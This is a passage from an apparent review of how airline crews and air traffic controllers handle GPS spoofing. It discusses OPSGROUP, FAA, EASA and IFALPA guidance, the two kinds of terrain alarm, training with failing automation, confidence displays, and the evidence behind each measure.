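The crew guidance in the 2024 report from OPSGROUP offers a way out of this dilemma. It draws on the practices of crews who had flown through spoofing and on advice from manufacturers and other experts, and it leaves the airline's own procedures in charge. In outline, the crew does the following:

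1. *Before the flight*, it works out where spoofing is likely to begin and end. It agrees what to do if the terrain alarm sounds in cruise, on the approach, or again on a second approach. It also sets a mechanical watch, because the aircraft's clock may fail.
2. *About 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before the area*, it starts preparing the aircraft. It deselects GPS in the navigation computer and sets the clock to run independently. If the airline has approved this, it also inhibits the look-ahead terrain function at cruise altitude.
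3. *During spoofing*, it navigates by ground beacons or inertial systems and asks a controller to confirm its position if necessary. It sets reminders to undo every changed setting, and ties them to a place on the route because the clock may be wrong.
4. *After leaving the area*, it waits for a period of normal GPS readings, such as ten minutes, then restores the settings and looks for systems that have not recovered.
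5. *Before the approach*, it reviews the difference between the two kinds of terrain alarm. It must obey the basic alarm, which uses the radio altimeter, without delay.

The FAA describes the dilemma as one in which the pilot must trust or distrust the terrain system as a whole. The procedure divides that decision by source and by phase of flight. At 35,000 feet the aircraft is above all terrain, so the crew loses almost nothing by inhibiting the look-ahead alarm. Near the ground, the crew still has the basic alarm. The procedure puts the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend into checklist form.

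A crew that has left the spoofed area may hear the look-ahead alarm while descending among hills. The guidance advises crews to expect false alarms there and to agree on a response beforehand, but it does not specify the response. The earlier worked example suggests climbing unless an independent check shows that the way is clear.

The procedure also addresses only satellite spoofing. In the Oxford simulator study, the hypothetical attacker triggered the basic alarm with false radio echoes, and a crew following this guidance would climb in response. Climbing is still the right response while such attacks are rare, because an unneeded climb near an airport usually does little harm compared with hitting the ground.

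### Added tasks and settings left wrong

The guidance lists 15 items for a crew that has confirmed spoofing, on top of the ordinary work of the flight. Franklin warns that workload rises quickly as crews compare navigation sources, change procedures and talk to controllers, and that stress can lead them to focus on the technical problem and lose track of the rest of the flight. The attacked pilots over Munich narrowed their attention in a similar way, looking less at their basic flight instruments.

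A crew may also forget to restore a setting. The earlier example assumed danger on 1 approach in 10,000 and a crash 100,000 times as bad as an unneeded climb. Suppose that inhibiting the look-ahead alarm spares crews an unneeded climb on 1 flight in 10, and that they forget to restore it on 1 flight in 100. Over a million flights, crews avoid 100,000 unneeded climbs, but 10,000 flights land without the alarm, and one of those is in danger. If that flight crashes, the loss equals the benefit of all the avoided climbs.

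The figures are invented, and the basic alarm might save that flight. A crew that would have ignored a false alarm in cruise also gains less from inhibiting it. But the example shows that the reminder to restore the setting matters as much as the step that changes it.

Some of the suggested checks can miss spoofing. For example, OPSGROUP advises crews to compare the aircraft's GPS with a handheld receiver that is partly shielded from signals near the horizon. Spoofing is a likely explanation if the two disagree, but agreement is only weak evidence against it, because the same false signal may have affected both.

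Aircraft systems do not always recover from GPS interference, even after the crew restores the settings. *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers' Perspective* (Murphy, 2026) reports Boeing's data from 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30 percent of them (90,532) had symptoms of GPS interference. The symptoms cleared before landing on 92 percent of the affected flights, but persisted on roughly 7,200. The recovery rate was 88 percent after position errors and 77 percent after errors in the date or time. A crew that has followed every step may therefore still have to make its approach with faulty equipment.

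### The newest guidance

Later guidance is consistent with most of this procedure. According to Ryan, in *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the FAA's revised guide of March 2026 advises crews to check their position against sources other than satellites, keep an independent time reference and prefer approaches that use ground beacons after a suspected attack. The guide is advisory. Beauchamp, in *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide*, a notice for operators of Bombardier jets, says the first edition was neither formal policy nor regulation and might not apply to every aircraft.

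IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, adds that the effects can last into the aircraft's next flight, so crews should record suspected interference in the technical log for mechanics to reset the equipment. If a navigation-accuracy alert appears during an approach in cloud, the federation considers it safe to break off the approach, provided the climb-out does not depend on satellite navigation.

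The sources differ most on what to switch off. *GNSS Signal Integrity*, a briefing note from the Honourable Company of Air Pilots, a British professional body, suggests that airlines consider procedures for switching off satellite navigation before aircraft enter a known spoofing area, though many crews cannot switch it off completely. EASA's July 2026 bulletin tells crews to follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft and does not itself recommend inhibiting the terrain function. That caution makes sense because the effects of a setting vary between aircraft. However, two crews hearing the same alarm in the same airspace may then properly respond differently, and CANSO lists inconsistent crew responses among the difficulties for controllers.

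Manufacturers are still revising their instructions. Airbus puts procedures in its operating manuals and updates them as it confirms new effects in the cockpit. Boeing has issued bulletins and checklists, according to Murphy, but updates to the terrain warning system and a programme of simulation and crew training were still in progress in 2026.

EASA's bulletin also introduces a radio call, "GNSS PULL UP", which pilots use to announce that they are climbing in response to a satellite-based terrain alarm. The controller can then warn nearby aircraft. In April 2026 CANSO had listed the lack of a standard phrase for emergency climbs as a problem. The call should make it less dangerous to climb in response to a false alarm, which strengthens the case for climbing when in doubt, although it does not help pilots decide whether an alarm is genuine.

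### Checks that depend on the ground

Asking a controller for the aircraft's position is one of the most useful steps, and IATA recommends it before any troubleshooting. It works only if the controller has a source that the attacker has not affected. In August 2024, according to CANSO, every aircraft on one control sector's radar screen jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two aircraft at the edge of the region disappeared. Three of the five radars had been using satellite signals to keep time. Engineers disconnected the radars' satellite antennas and switched to other clocks.

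Radar normally measures position without satellites, so it would have passed as an independent check, but its clock was the weak point. An organisation therefore has to trace where a source gets its timing, as well as its position data, before relying on that source to check another.

IATA also wants air traffic control providers to maintain minimum safe altitude warnings, which compare the pressure altitude an aircraft reports with the lowest safe altitude for the area. Satellite signals do not affect pressure altitude, but the system also needs the aircraft's position, which must come from radar rather than the aircraft's own broadcasts. These warnings also have a cry-wolf problem, since Friedman-Berg and colleagues estimate that most of them in American en-route control are nuisances.

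Crews have no control over most of this equipment. A checklist instruction to use ground beacons doesn't help them where the nearest beacon has closed. CANSO reports that ICAO's Fourteenth Air Navigation Conference recommended that states keep enough conventional navigation aids to maintain safety during interference.

### Training with automation that fails

EASA recommends that crews' regular ground training cover jamming and spoofing, and IATA suggests that airlines consider simulator sessions. Experiments on automation that was not under attack give some reason to prefer simulator sessions.

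In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, half of them experienced a few wrong diagnoses, while the others learned only that the aid could be wrong. The researchers then compared the readings each person checked with those needed to verify a diagnosis. The people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked significantly more, though participants in general still checked too little. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

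This is direct evidence that experiencing failures changes people's checking more than a verbal warning does. It is weaker evidence about their final decisions, because few people in such a small group will follow any one wrong diagnosis.

Later work suggests that the kind of failure people experience in training matters. In 2016 Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. For one group the automation always worked, for another it misdiagnosed faults, and for a third it failed to detect them. In a test a week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had apparently learned to watch for faults the automation missed, but not to question its diagnoses. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test.

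If this applies to pilots, a simulator session with only false terrain alarms could teach crews to doubt alarms without preparing them for an alarm that fails to sound or a map that drifts. It could even do harm by rewarding every override. A better session would mix false alarms with genuine ones and include an attack that sets off no alarm. Varying the order should also help. In a 2018 experiment with 20 airline pilots, Landman and colleagues found that those who had practised with unpredictable and varied problems coped better with a surprise than those who had practised with predictable ones.

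The experiment with seafarers in the Istanbul Strait suggests that a briefing alone can help. But those seafarers faced the attack soon after the briefing, while an airline crew may first encounter spoofing months after a class.

### Displays of confidence and disagreement

In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter tested whether a display can help pilots judge an aid from moment to moment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, judged the aid's accuracy better, and was more likely to reverse an action that was not working.

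Helldin and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2013 with 59 drivers of a simulated automated car in snow. Drivers who saw a display of the automation's uncertainty took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which was an improvement because the automation was having difficulty.

In both experiments the confidence reading was informative because the system's difficulties affected it. But a spoofed receiver can report high confidence in a false position, as the one on the tanker near Novorossiysk did. A confidence display that uses the same falsified data could therefore increase an operator's trust in that position.

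CANSO describes a score from 0 to 14 that monitoring systems calculate from the estimate of position error an aircraft broadcasts along with its position. A score of 7 means an error below 0.6 nautical miles, and any lower score counts as an incident. The score helps to reveal jamming, but it relies on the aircraft's own equipment, which may not detect false signals.

The second measure, from the satellite surveillance company Aireon, compares when different satellites receive the same broadcast. Radio waves travel about 30 kilometres in 100 microseconds. If the claimed position implies that one satellite should receive the signal 2,000 microseconds before another, but the actual gap is 1,900, the difference between the aircraft's distances to the two satellites is off by 30 kilometres. The claimed position must be false, even if the aircraft's receiver reports high accuracy. Air traffic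 control providers can use this check, but the crew would still have to hear the result from the ground.

Some navigation displays can also show disagreement between position sources directly, using separate symbols for the GPS, inertial and computed positions. OPSGROUP lists the GPS symbol drifting away from the other two among the signs of spoofing. The designer has to decide how large a gap should set off an alert. An inertial system drifts without GPS, so a narrow limit produces false alerts on long flights, while a wide one lets an attacker shift the position gradually without exceeding it. If the inertial system uses GPS to correct its drift, the GPS and inertial symbols may move together and show no gap.

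Some aircraft systems automatically compare GPS with other sensors. Engineers designed these comparisons for failed signals, and Murphy calls their effectiveness against spoofing "unquantified". He also acknowledges that spoofing can produce misleading guidance without warning the crew.

EASA supports a simpler display, a tablet map of recent interference along the route. Crews can use it to judge how likely spoofing is before an alarm sounds. In the worked example, that likelihood determined whether a "clear" radar reading justified ignoring the alarm. The map is not updated instantly and cannot show whether a particular reading is false.

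### Experimental results and expert judgment

Most of the official advice comes from experience and engineering knowledge, while most of the experiments tested simpler measures under easier conditions.

| Measure | Basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with failing automation | Experiments in simulated process control | The failures were not deliberate |
| Continually updated confidence | Simulator experiments with pilots and drivers | An attacker can make the system confident and wrong |
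| Briefing about attacks | An experiment with seafarers | Nobody tested whether they would reject true positions |
| Warning of a suspected attack | Experiments with pilots, officers and users of AI agents | Results varied, and false warnings can cause errors |
| Deselecting GPS and inhibiting the look-ahead alarm | Crew experience and expert judgment | How often crews leave settings wrong |
| Different responses to the two terrain alarms | Knowledge of how the alarms work | Whether crews can tell them apart under stress |
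| "GNSS PULL UP" call and interference maps | Expert judgment | Their effect on pilots' decisions |

Expert judgment can be very good evidence on technical points. For example, no experiment with volunteers is needed to establish that a radio altimeter works without satellites. But engineering knowledge cannot establish whether a tired crew will remember this when a voice shouts "pull up!", because that is a question about behaviour.

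### Whether to teach suspicion

Advisers disagree more about what attitude should prompt operators to check than about checking itself. IFALPA wants pilots to constantly monitor their equipment for discrepancies, and to consider before the flight that a terrain warning may be false or that a genuine one may not come. The argument for teaching this doubt is that people seldom think of an attack unprompted, and that the briefed seafarers were more suspicious and more successful.

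Nyikos and colleagues do not want pilots to improvise a diagnosis, because pilots' expertise varies and airlines no longer accept improvised troubleshooting of mechanical faults. They prefer equipment that detects the problem, notifies the crew and leads to a set procedure. They concede that designers would first have to identify attacks correctly and choose sensible alert thresholds. Boeing's account of undetected misleading guidance suggests that such equipment is still some way off, so for now crews have to do part of the detecting.

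Doubt can also do harm when the data are true. IFALPA itself and EASA's *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* warn that crews who have had false alerts may ignore a real one or respond late. In experiments, some people also rejected more true data after the false warning over Munich or after training on altered mammograms.

The evidence for training operators to be generally suspicious is weak. Operators learn that something may be false but not what, and Grazioli's shoppers gained little from being prompted in this way. It is more promising to teach operators which readings share a source, which signs call for a check and which source can settle it, because they can then finish the check and go back to trusting whatever passes. No experiment has compared the two kinds of training on the same mixture of true and false alarms.

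Pilots have little time to question a basic ground-proximity alarm. An aircraft 500 feet above the ground and descending at 3,000 feet a minute will hit the ground in ten seconds. A pilot who spends five seconds deciding whether the alarm is genuine has used half the time available to climb. Pilots should therefore raise any doubts about the alarm in the preflight briefing or the post-flight report.
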